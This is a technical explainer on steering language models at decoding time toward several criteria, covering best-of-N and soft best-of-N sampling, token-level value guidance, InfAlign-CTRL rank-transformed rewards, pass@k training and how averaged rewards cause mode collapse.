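# Training a language model to be steered towards several criteria at inference time

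## How a trained model is steered at decoding

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it samples one. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response. Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy* π, where π(y | x) is the probability of the response y given the prompt x. Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, means shifting this distribution towards responses that people want.

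Developers can change a trained model's behavior by training it further, which changes its weights, or by leaving the weights alone and changing how it produces responses when someone uses it. The second approach is called inference-time alignment, and its simplest form is to draw several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Many systems combine the two approaches. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers rarely use an aligned model without some inference-time procedure, although standard training ignores that procedure. This mismatch matters more when one model has to serve several conflicting criteria, because each user may then want a different selection rule. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) proposes inference-aware meta-alignment (IAMA), which takes all of those rules into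 account when training a single model.

### Rewards and the standard training objective

A criterion such as helpfulness has to become a number before anyone can optimise it. A reward model r(x, y) supplies the number. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single score. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the preferred response y⁺ above that of the rejected response y⁻. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give the usual loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

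−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores and 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, and a 3 from one reward model is not comparable with a 3 from another.

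Given a reward, the standard training objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over responses drawn from π. The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this round of training, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest, whatever that did to the model's other abilities. Balashankar and colleagues describe the penalty as a way of learning two tasks at once, the new one and everything the earlier model could already do, and they prove this for a simple class of models.

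The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The *exponentially tilted distribution* multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by 2.7; with β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Reinforcement learning on a real model only approximates this distribution, which is also the exact target of some decoding methods.

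### Conflicting criteria and the Pareto front

All of this assumes a single reward. The classic case of two rewards is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), which collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one of these datasets scored much worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would have scored at chance, so the result suggests that the two sets of judgements oppose each other. In an example from *Safe RLHF* (2023), a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the more complete and better organised of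 two replies is rated more helpful but less harmless.

Training on either reward alone shows how large the effect can be. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B in several ways and scored the results with one reward model per criterion.

| How Mistral-7B was trained | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
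| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Helpfulness under a harm constraint (Safe RLHF) | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| Gradient-adaptive, first setting | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Gradient-adaptive, second setting | 7.67 | 6.81 |

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The gradient-adaptive model in its first setting dominates the starting model, the constrained model and the model from multiple-gradient descent. It does not dominate the same model in its second setting, which is slightly more helpful and less harmless, or either of the two lopsided models. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no attainable policy dominates. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes it as the trade-offs "from which no objective can be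 improved without sacrificing another".

The table also shows that conflict is a matter of degree. Both scores could rise well above 2.33 and 1.78 together, and a gain on one criterion has to lower the other only near the front. Nobody knows where the true front lies, because experiments can only compare trained policies. A measured trade-off can also overstate the conflict between criteria. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports that safety and helpfulness fell along one descending line (R² = 0.77) across many ways of training four open-weight models to use software tools. Training on the average of the two scores only produced another point on that line. Yet the training data contained runs that did well on both, for instance by gathering information first and then offering the user clear options. Some of the apparent conflict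 therefore came from the training method rather than the tasks.

Merging the criteria into one reward model does not clearly help either. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Of the test items that at least one single-criterion model judged correctly, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This comparison strongly favours the single-criterion models, because it counts every item that either of them got right. Bai and colleagues also found that larger reward models handle mixed data much better. Still, the result is a reason to keep one reward model per criterion and decide later how much each should count.

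A developer can set the balance between criteria during training by maximising a weighted sum of the rewards. This produces a single policy at one point on the Pareto front, with that balance fixed in the model's parameters. A user who wants a different balance needs a different model or a different way of generating responses from this one.

### Decoding as a map between distributions

Balashankar and colleagues, and later Takakura and colleagues, describe a decoding method as a map T from a policy π to another policy T[π], the distribution of the responses that users receive. The model's weights stay the same. If each criterion i has its own reward rᵢ and its own method Tᵢ, a single model π yields a policy Tᵢ[π] for each criterion, and switching between them requires no training.

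In this setting, the *base model* is the model that the decoding method samples from. Elsewhere the phrase often means a model straight from pretraining, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The base models here usually do follow instructions. For example, Takakura and colleagues start from a reproduction of Alpaca 7B and from Mistral 7B Instruct, both instruction-tuned.

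### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses independently from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It needs N generations, while ordinary sampling needs one.

The distribution of the returned response has a simple form. Let C(y) be the share of the model's own responses that score no higher than y. All N draws score at or below y with probability C(y)^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner:

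T[π](y) = N · C(y)^(N−1) · π(y)

So best-of-N multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its rank and never exceeds N. With N = 4, the very best responses become 4 times as likely, a median response (C = 0.5) becomes half as likely, and one at the 25th percentile becomes a sixteenth as likely. The factor equals 1 at C = 0.63, so only the top 37% of responses become more likely. The size of the reward differences doesn't matter, so doubling every score leaves the outcome unchanged.

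How far does this move the model? The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor over the returned responses. For them log C averages −1/N, which gives

log N − (N−1)/N

or 0.64 nats at N = 4 and 1.84 at N = 16 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Papers had long quoted this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, which can be far from the truth when the model has few distinct responses. Their example is a fair coin with heads as the better outcome. Best-of-4 returns tails one time in 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats. However large N becomes, it cannot pass log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where drawing the same response twice is very unlikely, the formula is close to exact.

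The bound holds for every reward function, so it is the same for choosing the most helpful of four responses as for choosing the most harmless of four, even if the two chosen texts are very different. Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-N response beats a single ordinary draw at most N/(N+1) of the time as scored by the reward model, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. Most of the gain comes at small N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an imperfect reward model, a large enough N can lower true quality.

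### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring response, so N is its only control. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature τ as a second. The method still draws and scores N responses, but it picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/τ). It approaches ordinary best-of-N as τ approaches zero, and a single draw from the base model as τ grows, because all N candidates become equally likely.

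With many draws the result approaches

T[π](y) ∝ exp( r(y)/τ ) · π(y)

This is again the tilted distribution, the exact solution of KL-regularised training, with τ in place of β. In principle, soft best-of-N therefore gives a user the model that further training on reward r would have produced, and the user can change r from one prompt to the next. Takakura and colleagues define soft best-of-N by this limiting formula.

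The limit can be far away. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes a toy model with three possible responses, and the figures below are calculated from its probabilities and rewards.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.016 | 0.164 | 0.820 |
| Probability under the base model | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| After best-of-4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| After exact tilting, τ = 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

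The tilted distribution gives response C a probability of more than half. Four draws contain C only 19% of the time, so no rule for choosing among four candidates can return it more often than that. In general, the divergence between the procedure and its target shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/N. At τ = 0.25 this bound is about 13.2/N, so 132 draws are needed to guarantee a divergence within 0.1 nats. A larger τ tilts the distribution less and requires far fewer draws for the same guarantee.

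### Guiding each token with a value function

Both of these methods generate complete responses before selecting one. An alternative is to intervene at every token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version. For an unfinished response, V is the average of exp(r/τ) over all the ways the base model might complete it. At each step, the sampler multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the V of the text including that token, rescales the products to sum to 1, and draws the next token from the resulting distribution.

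This samples from the tilted distribution exactly. The value V of a partial text is the average of the values one token later, so the rescaling at each step divides by the V of the text so far. In the product of all the steps, each intermediate V appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the base model's probability for the whole response, times exp(r/τ), divided by a constant.

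Computing V exactly would mean averaging over a vast number of continuations, so in practice a second network learns to estimate it, and the errors add up. In one construction by Rohatgi and colleagues, the estimate is too high by a small factor, 1 + ε, whenever a certain symbol has just appeared. The gap between the resulting distribution and the correct one then grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the length of the response, until it reaches its maximum. They propose a sampler that sometimes deletes tokens and tries again, with probabilities that keep such errors from accumulating.

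Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier, simpler and widely cited variant in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They train a "prefix scorer" to predict the expected reward of a partial response, and multiply each token's probability by an exponential of that prediction. The exact rule instead averages the exponential of the reward, which can give a different result. Suppose that one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both get the same score from the prefix scorer, but the exact rule at τ = 0.25 favours the second by a factor of nearly four, because it can lead to a reward of 1. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one for whole responses.

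The method still has two practical advantages. It can combine prefix scorers for several rewards at decoding without further training, which allows direct steering between criteria. It can also use the scorer on blocks of text, by sampling K continuations of a fixed length, keeping the one with the highest score, and repeating from there. In the paper's experiments, this blockwise approach reached the same reward as best-of-K over whole responses with up to ten times fewer candidates.

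### What selection cannot supply

Suppose that a share q of a model's responses to some prompt would suit a particular user, and that the reward model always recognises such a response. The chance that N draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses as the ceiling for perfect selection. If q is 10%, best-of-4 finds a suitable response 34% of the time, and best-of-16 81%. If q is 1%, best-of-16 finds one 15% of the time, just under the 16% limit set by the earlier rule that best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely. If q is zero, best-of-N never finds one, however large N is.

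Drawing several answers from a real model helps less than its average success rate would suggest. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports results for a text model before reinforcement learning, on problems with a correct answer. A single draw was right 18.41% of the time. At least one answer was right in 42.08% of attempts with four draws, 65.02% with 16 and 80.37% with 64. If every problem had the same 18.41% chance of a right answer on each draw, 16 draws would have included one 96% of the time. The actual rate was lower because the chances differ between problems, and on many of them the model is almost never right, so extra draws help little. Users with unusual wishes are likely to face the same problem, and a model that does well on average can serve them badly.

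Theorists use *coverage* to mean how much probability the base model gives to the responses of some better policy. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that adequate coverage is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary for best-of-N to succeed. Huang and colleagues show that it is also necessary, in the worst case, for every method that samples and scores responses. Their measure of coverage is 1/q in the simple case above, which is 100 when q is 1%. At that level, any such method falls short of the better policy on some problems by at least 2.5 times the reward model's typical error, however much computation it uses.

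Token-by-token guidance partly loosens the constraint. If each token in a 20-token response needs only a doubling of its probability, the probability of the whole response must rise about a millionfold. Sampling complete responses would take on the order of a million draws, whereas an exact value function could build that response step by step. However, nobody has an exact value function, and token-by-token guidance still cannot produce a token to which the base model gives no probability. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats dependence on the base model's candidates as a basic limitation of sampling methods. It instead uses the reward model's gradients to insert a few extra tokens that steer the text in the right direction.

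The base model therefore limits what best-of-N selection can achieve, and training can raise that limit much more than extra draws can. If only 1% of the model's outputs meet the criteria, it would take 168 draws to reach the 81% success rate that 16 draws give when 10% do.

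## Training for one criterion and a known decoding method

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of a single response, but a system that uses best-of-4 samples four responses and returns the best one. A model can do well on the first objective and poorly on the second. Suppose one policy always writes responses worth 0.6, while another writes responses worth 1.0 in 40% of draws and 0.2 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.52, so standard training favours it. With best-of-4, the first policy still scores 0.60, but the second averages 0.90.

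Standard training can even make selection less effective. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with the usual reward for each program it wrote. On the CodeContests programming problems, the share it solved with a single attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Results on a second set of problems, LiveCodeBench, followed the same pattern. The trained model's outputs were more confident and less varied, and it almost never produced correct programs that had been rare before training. *POPE* (2026) describes a related effect called *ray interference*, in which gains on problems the model can already solve compete with gains on new ones during training.

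Inference-aware training avoids the mismatch by maximising the reward obtained after decoding. For a single criterion, researchers have either changed the reward and kept the usual algorithm, or given credit to a set of responses instead of to each response separately.

### The win rate after decoding

InfAlign, the framework of Balashankar and colleagues, takes the first route. It starts from the *win rate*, the probability that a response from the trained model scores higher than a response from the reference model to the same prompt, with ties counted as half. The *inference-time win rate* applies the decoding method T to both models before comparing them. Training then maximises

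W_T(π ≻ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where W_T is the probability that a response from T[π] beats one from T[π_ref]. The KL penalty still compares the two models before decoding. Balashankar and colleagues chose this because the same model has to stay useful for other tasks, with other decoding methods or none. If the penalty compared T[π] with T[π_ref] instead, a change of variables would turn the problem back into standard alignment.

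Their first result is that some transformed reward R always exists for which ordinary KL-regularised training, with R in place of r, produces the optimal policy π*. The proof takes one line. Set R(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ), and the tilted distribution from the previous section is exactly π*. This shows that nobody needs a new training algorithm, but it gives no way to find R, because the formula contains the answer. A second theorem is more informative. The reward and the policy must satisfy

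π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β )

R(y) = ∂W_T / ∂π(y), evaluated at π = π*

The second equation defines R(y) as the rate at which the win rate rises when the response y becomes slightly more likely. Without a decoding method, this rate is the share of the reference model's responses that y beats, which does not depend on the policy. With best-of-N, it does depend on the policy, so R and π* depend on each other. Making a good response more likely raises the win rate only a little if the model already writes a better one in most sets of four, but a lot if it does not.

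Starting with a guess and alternating between the two equations is not feasible for a real language model, because each update of R requires a sum over every response the model could write. It is also unclear whether this method would reach the best policy.

### Replacing rewards with ranks

Balashankar and colleagues make the problem tractable by replacing each response's reward with its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. This rank, called the *calibrated reward* u, is the fraction of those responses that have a lower reward.

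If no two responses tie, the ranks of the reference model's responses are exactly uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, reward model or reference model. This follows from the definition of rank, since 30% of the responses must be in the bottom 30%. Raw scores don't have this property. When the researchers scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model, the relation between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt.

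Best-of-N also uses only the order of the responses. How a policy spreads its probability over ranks therefore determines both its win rate after best-of-N and its KL divergence. A researcher can compare reward transformations on a toy model whose "responses" are numbers between 0 and 1, and the conclusions apply to any language model to the extent that ties are rare.

The table below applies the paper's formulas to two such policies. One draws evenly from the top half of the reference model's responses. The other puts 58% of its probability on the top tenth and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining responses. Worst-of-N, in the last row, means drawing N responses and keeping the lowest-scoring one, as an attacker looking for a harmful answer would.

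| | Even over the top half | 58% on the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Win rate, one draw each | 75% | 74% |
| Win rate, best-of-4 each | 69% | 86% |
| Win rate, worst-of-4 each | 97% | 70% |

No single policy is best for single draws, best-of-4 and worst-of-4. The two policies are equally far from the reference model and almost equally good when one response is drawn. Under best-of-4, the second is far better because only one of the four responses needs to be excellent. Under worst-of-4, one bad response decides the outcome, so the first policy is far better.

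On the toy model, the coupled equations are also solvable. For best-of-N, the transformed reward for rank u becomes

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv, integrated from v = u to v = 1

where F(v) is the share of the trained policy's responses with rank below v. Everything here is a function of one number, so a computer can alternate between Φ and F until they stop changing. The first step already shows the shape of the answer. At the start F(v) = v, and with N = 4, moving a response from rank 0.4 to rank 0.5 adds 0.014 to its reward. Moving it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 1.19, about 85 times as much.

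For practical use, Balashankar and colleagues replace this numerical solution with a simple family of curves:

Φ(u) = sign(t) · e^(tu)

With t = 10, the reward rises about 8,100 times as much over the top tenth of ranks as over the bottom tenth. Training then favors excellent responses and barely distinguishes a poor response at rank 0.1 from one at 0.2, which suits best-of-N. With t = −10, the ratio is reversed, and almost all of the reward comes from getting out of the lowest ranks, which suits worst-of-N. The reward includes the factor sign(t) because e^(tu) falls as u rises when t is negative, so without the minus sign training would reward bad responses.

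In the toy model, t = 5 was almost as good as the numerical solution for best-of-2, as was t = 10 for best-of-4. The corresponding values for worst-of-2 and worst-of-4 were −5 and −10. Using the rank itself as the reward is optimal for a single draw, and using its logarithm is nearly optimal, but both did worse than these curves when the best or worst of several draws was selected.

### InfAlign-CTRL on real models

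The resulting method, InfAlign-CTRL (for "calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning"), has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw K = 100 responses from the reference model and score them with the reward model.
2. During training, give each new response a rank u, the share of those 100 that it beats, and convert the rank to sign(t) · e^(tu).
3. Use the converted value as the reward in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the usual KL penalty.

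When ranks are estimated from 100 samples, the paper's error bound implies that, with 95% probability, no response's estimated rank is off by more than 0.14. With t = 10, an error that large could change the reward by a factor of four. Near the top, where the curve is steep, the typical error is smaller, about 0.02 at a true rank of 0.95. Drawing the 100 responses requires no weight updates and can be done once, before training starts. Balashankar and colleagues estimate that this step took about 29% of total training time in their experiments.

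They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and summaries of Reddit posts. The policy was Google's PaLM-2 S, which they had first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in each dataset. A reward model of the same size provided the training signal, and a larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the responses. They compared the method with PPO on the raw reward, IPO (which optimises the win rate of a single draw), and BOND and BonBon, which train a model to imitate best-of-N in one draw. A policy can usually raise its win rate by moving further from the reference model, so they ran each method at several penalty strengths and compared curves of win rate against KL divergence.

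| Task | Decoding method | Largest gain in win rate over the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-4 | 3% |
| Reddit summaries | Best-of-4 | 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-4 | 5% |

The choice of t carried over from the toy model, with t = 5 doing better at best-of-2 and t = 10 at best-of-4. A developer does not need to know N exactly, because both settings beat all the earlier methods at N = 2, 4 and 32. The advantage on helpfulness and summaries was larger at 32 than at 4. The method also helped with a procedure that keeps drawing responses until one reaches the reference model's 85th percentile, up to a limit of 32 draws.

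These are "up to" figures, taken from the most favourable points on the curves. The judge matched human preferences on only 76% to 78% of pairs, although agreement between human raters is often no higher. It also came from the same model family as the training reward and was trained on the same datasets, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. Part of the gain is unrelated to decoding. Using ranks without the exponential, the method already beat IPO, BOND and BonBon at a single draw on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summaries. The exponential version still did better than the plain ranks at best-of-4, and this comparison isolates the effect of preparing for selection.

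### Giving credit to a set of answers

Mathematics and programming have a simpler version of the problem, because a program can check whether an answer is right. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. For scores with more than two values, such as the share of tests a program passes, the equivalent is *max@k*, the expected highest score among k responses. Both equal the expected reward after best-of-k when the selector makes no mistakes, and pass@1 is the performance with a single response. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) treats them as cases of a broader goal, the expected usefulness of a set of k responses.

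If the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the ceiling given earlier for perfect selection. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 8, this multiplier is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Maximising pass@k therefore shifts training effort towards hard problems.

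The difficulty is that "take the maximum" is not an operation through which one can differentiate a model's choices. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a short derivation that gets around it. The goal is

J = E[ max(r₁, …, r_k) ]

where r₁ to r_k are the rewards of k independent responses. The probability of drawing a particular set is the product π(y₁) · … · π(y_k), and the gradient of a product equals the product times the sum of the gradients of the logarithms. So

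∇J = E[ max(r₁, …, r_k) · Σᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ) ]

A computer can estimate this from samples, and the estimate is right on average. It is also very noisy, because every response in a set gets full credit for the best one. To reduce the noise, let mᵢ be the highest reward among the other k − 1 responses, and subtract it from the credit of response i:

∇J = E[ Σᵢ ( max(r₁, …, r_k) − mᵢ ) · ∇log π(yᵢ) ]

Subtracting mᵢ does not change the average gradient, because mᵢ does not depend on yᵢ and ∇log π(yᵢ) averages to zero over the model's own samples. That average is zero because probabilities always sum to one.

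The term in brackets is how much response i raised the best reward in the set. It is zero for every response except the best, which gets the difference between the best reward and the second best. If four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the last one gets 0.3 and the others get nothing. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, the model learns only from sets that contain exactly one right answer. Such sets are most common when p is about 1/k, so the model learns less from problems that are much easier or harder than that.

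Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the average credit from every response, which makes the estimate less noisy but changes the goal slightly. With k = 4, the new goal is to maximise three quarters of the best reward plus a quarter of the second best. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, with four responses per update, both versions did only slightly better than standard training. They report significant gains in pass@k on code generation. Their formula also covers majority voting, where the system returns the most common answer. A response then gets credit only if removing it would change the result of the vote.

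### What the trained models gained and lost

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this kind of training in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. They distinguish the true reward from the score of the verifier that picks the response, so training can in principle adapt to the verifier's errors. On MATH, their method raised the pass@32 of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 60.0% to 67.0%. Pass@32 is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers is right. Accuracy when a verifier chose among the 32 answers rose less, from 26.8% to 30.8%. With the trained model, the verifier picked a right answer for fewer than half of the problems where there was one to pick.

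Balashankar and colleagues raise a different objection, that this work's training objective has no KL penalty to protect the model's other abilities. This may be tolerable in a model that only solves mathematics problems, but not in a general assistant.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reduces the noise further. It draws n responses, more than k, and averages the same credit over every possible group of k among them. Sorting the rewards first means this takes little compute. The experiments used n = 16. With k = 8, a correct answer then gets a credit of 0.5 if it is the only correct one and 0.06 if there are four. If ten or more are correct, the credit is zero, because every group of eight contains at least two correct answers. Training therefore does not push the model to become more reliable on problems it already solves most of the time. The table shows this drawback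 by comparing the percentage of test problems solved after training with k = 1, which is standard training, and with k = 8.

| Model and task | k = 1: one draw | k = 1: 16 draws | k = 8: one draw | k = 8: 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 | 61.0 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 | 72.8 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
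| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 (easy) | 2.0 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 (easy) | 3.3 | 8.0 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and coding, training for selection scored 5 to 11 points higher than standard training with 16 draws and 1.5 to 4 points lower with one. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored higher in both cases. Standard training had stalled on these puzzles, with Gemma finding a correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% when trained with k = 8. Walder and Karkhanis think that rewarding the set made the model explore more. The loss at a single draw is partly avoidable. When they trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, the final model matched standard training at one draw and beat it at every larger number.

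Training programs usually draw one batch of responses and update the model several times on it, so after the first update the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. The exact correction multiplies k probability ratios for every group of k responses, which is far too slow. Since the ratios stay close to 1, Bagirov and colleagues replace each product with 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1, which is almost as accurate and much faster.

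Bagirov and colleagues trained the same Qwen coding model on the share of tests that each program passed, and measured the average best score among 128 attempts. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, their method raised the score from 0.619 to 0.710, while the next best method reached 0.673. On CodeContests the gain was small, from 0.710 to 0.718, but all four rival methods ended below the untrained model. One of these, the estimator of Walder and Karkhanis, scored below the untrained model on all five problem sets. Walder and Karkhanis had reported much better results, but their tests stopped at 16 draws. Bagirov and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt in training, so k was at most eight, and then selected from 128. Training a model for selection from a small set may not prepare it for selection from a set many times larger.

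Training for large sets of responses takes a lot of compute. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k responses, so training for best-of-32 with such an estimate takes at least 32 responses per prompt at every step.

### Why ranks are not enough for several rewards

InfAlign-CTRL doesn't need such large sets during training, and it works for open-ended tasks such as helpfulness. Takakura and colleagues point out that a developer can't extend it to several criteria by ranking each response on each one, because the rewards are correlated.

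Let u₁ be a response's rank for helpfulness and u₂ its rank for harmlessness. Each is still uniform on its own, but this does not determine their joint distribution. If the two reward models rank responses identically, 20% of responses are in the top fifth on both. If their scores are independent, 4% are, and if they rank responses in opposite orders, none are.

The choice of transformation depends on the answer. Suppose that a developer adds the two transformed ranks and trains on Φ(u₁) + Φ(u₂). The trained policy's distribution over helpfulness ranks is then proportional to

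e^(Φ(u₁)/β) · E[ e^(Φ(u₂)/β) | u₁ ]

where the second factor is an average over the reference model's responses with helpfulness rank u₁. With independent rewards this factor is constant, and the single-reward calculation still holds. With opposed rewards it equals e^(Φ(1−u₁)/β), which favours the least helpful responses as strongly as the first factor favours the most helpful. The same Φ and β therefore produce different policies, with different win rates and KL divergences, depending on the reward models, the reference model and the prompt. The toy model can no longer show in advance which t to use.

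Takakura and colleagues list two further restrictions that apply even with a single reward. The method optimises only the win rate against a reference model, and it handles only decoding methods of the best-of-N type. It can't handle soft best-of-N, for example, which weights each response by exp(r/τ) and so depends on the size of the reward, not only its rank.

A developer could restore the uniform distribution by adding the raw rewards and ranking the responses by their total. But that would train the model for having its responses selected by one fixed total, when one user may want the most helpful of four responses and another the most harmless.

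## The training objective for several criteria

Developers who train on several rewards usually take a weighted sum of them and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the total. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls this the dominant workaround and lists its known faults. The result depends on the scale of each reward, scores from differently calibrated reward models do not add up sensibly, and an update that serves one preference can undo an update that serves another. The sum can also favour responses that are acceptable on every criterion, so the trained model may stop writing the specialised ones that a selection rule would pick in best-of-N.

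### How an averaged reward narrows a model

In the tilted distribution, the exact solution of KL-regularised training, the rescaling constant cancels from the ratio between two responses. This leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · exp(Δ/β)

where Δ is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. A reward gap of Δ therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β).

Suppose a model is equally likely to write three responses to a prompt. One scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, another scores 0 and 1, and a bland third scores 0.6 on both. Their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. After training on the average with β = 0.01, the gap of 0.1 makes the bland response about 22,000 times as likely as either of the others. Best-of-4 on helpfulness then has almost no chance of finding the response that scores 1.

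In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider the same gap with β = 0.001, which they call a common setting. The factor is then e^100, or about 10^43. They conclude that even an optimiser that solved the problem perfectly would produce the loss of variety, so the loss is not a failure of training.

Raising β is a poor way to get more varied responses, because the penalty only keeps the policy close to the reference model. In toy experiments, a high β let the policy cover more of the good answers, but it also kept more of the bad ones. β sets how much extra reward a response needs to make up for being rare under the reference model. In one example, the reference model was about 6.7 times as likely to write an answer with a reward of 0.75 as one with a reward of 1.0. The optimal policy is more likely to write the better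 answer only if β is below 0.132.

When two answers have the same reward, the factor is 1 whatever β is, so the answers keep their original odds relative to each other. In practice, though, training can narrow the model further than its objective requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start.

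*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains mode collapse with an idealised model that has no KL penalty. Training samples the likelier correct answer more often and so reinforces it more often, until it has all the probability. The reward does not favour this outcome, because every split among correct answers earns the same. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The two accounts are closer than they look when rewards are equal, since an objective that scores two answers equally will not bring back one that training has dropped. The difference matters less for conflicting criteria, because averaged rewards are seldom exactly equal, and when they are unequal the optimum itself is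 narrow.

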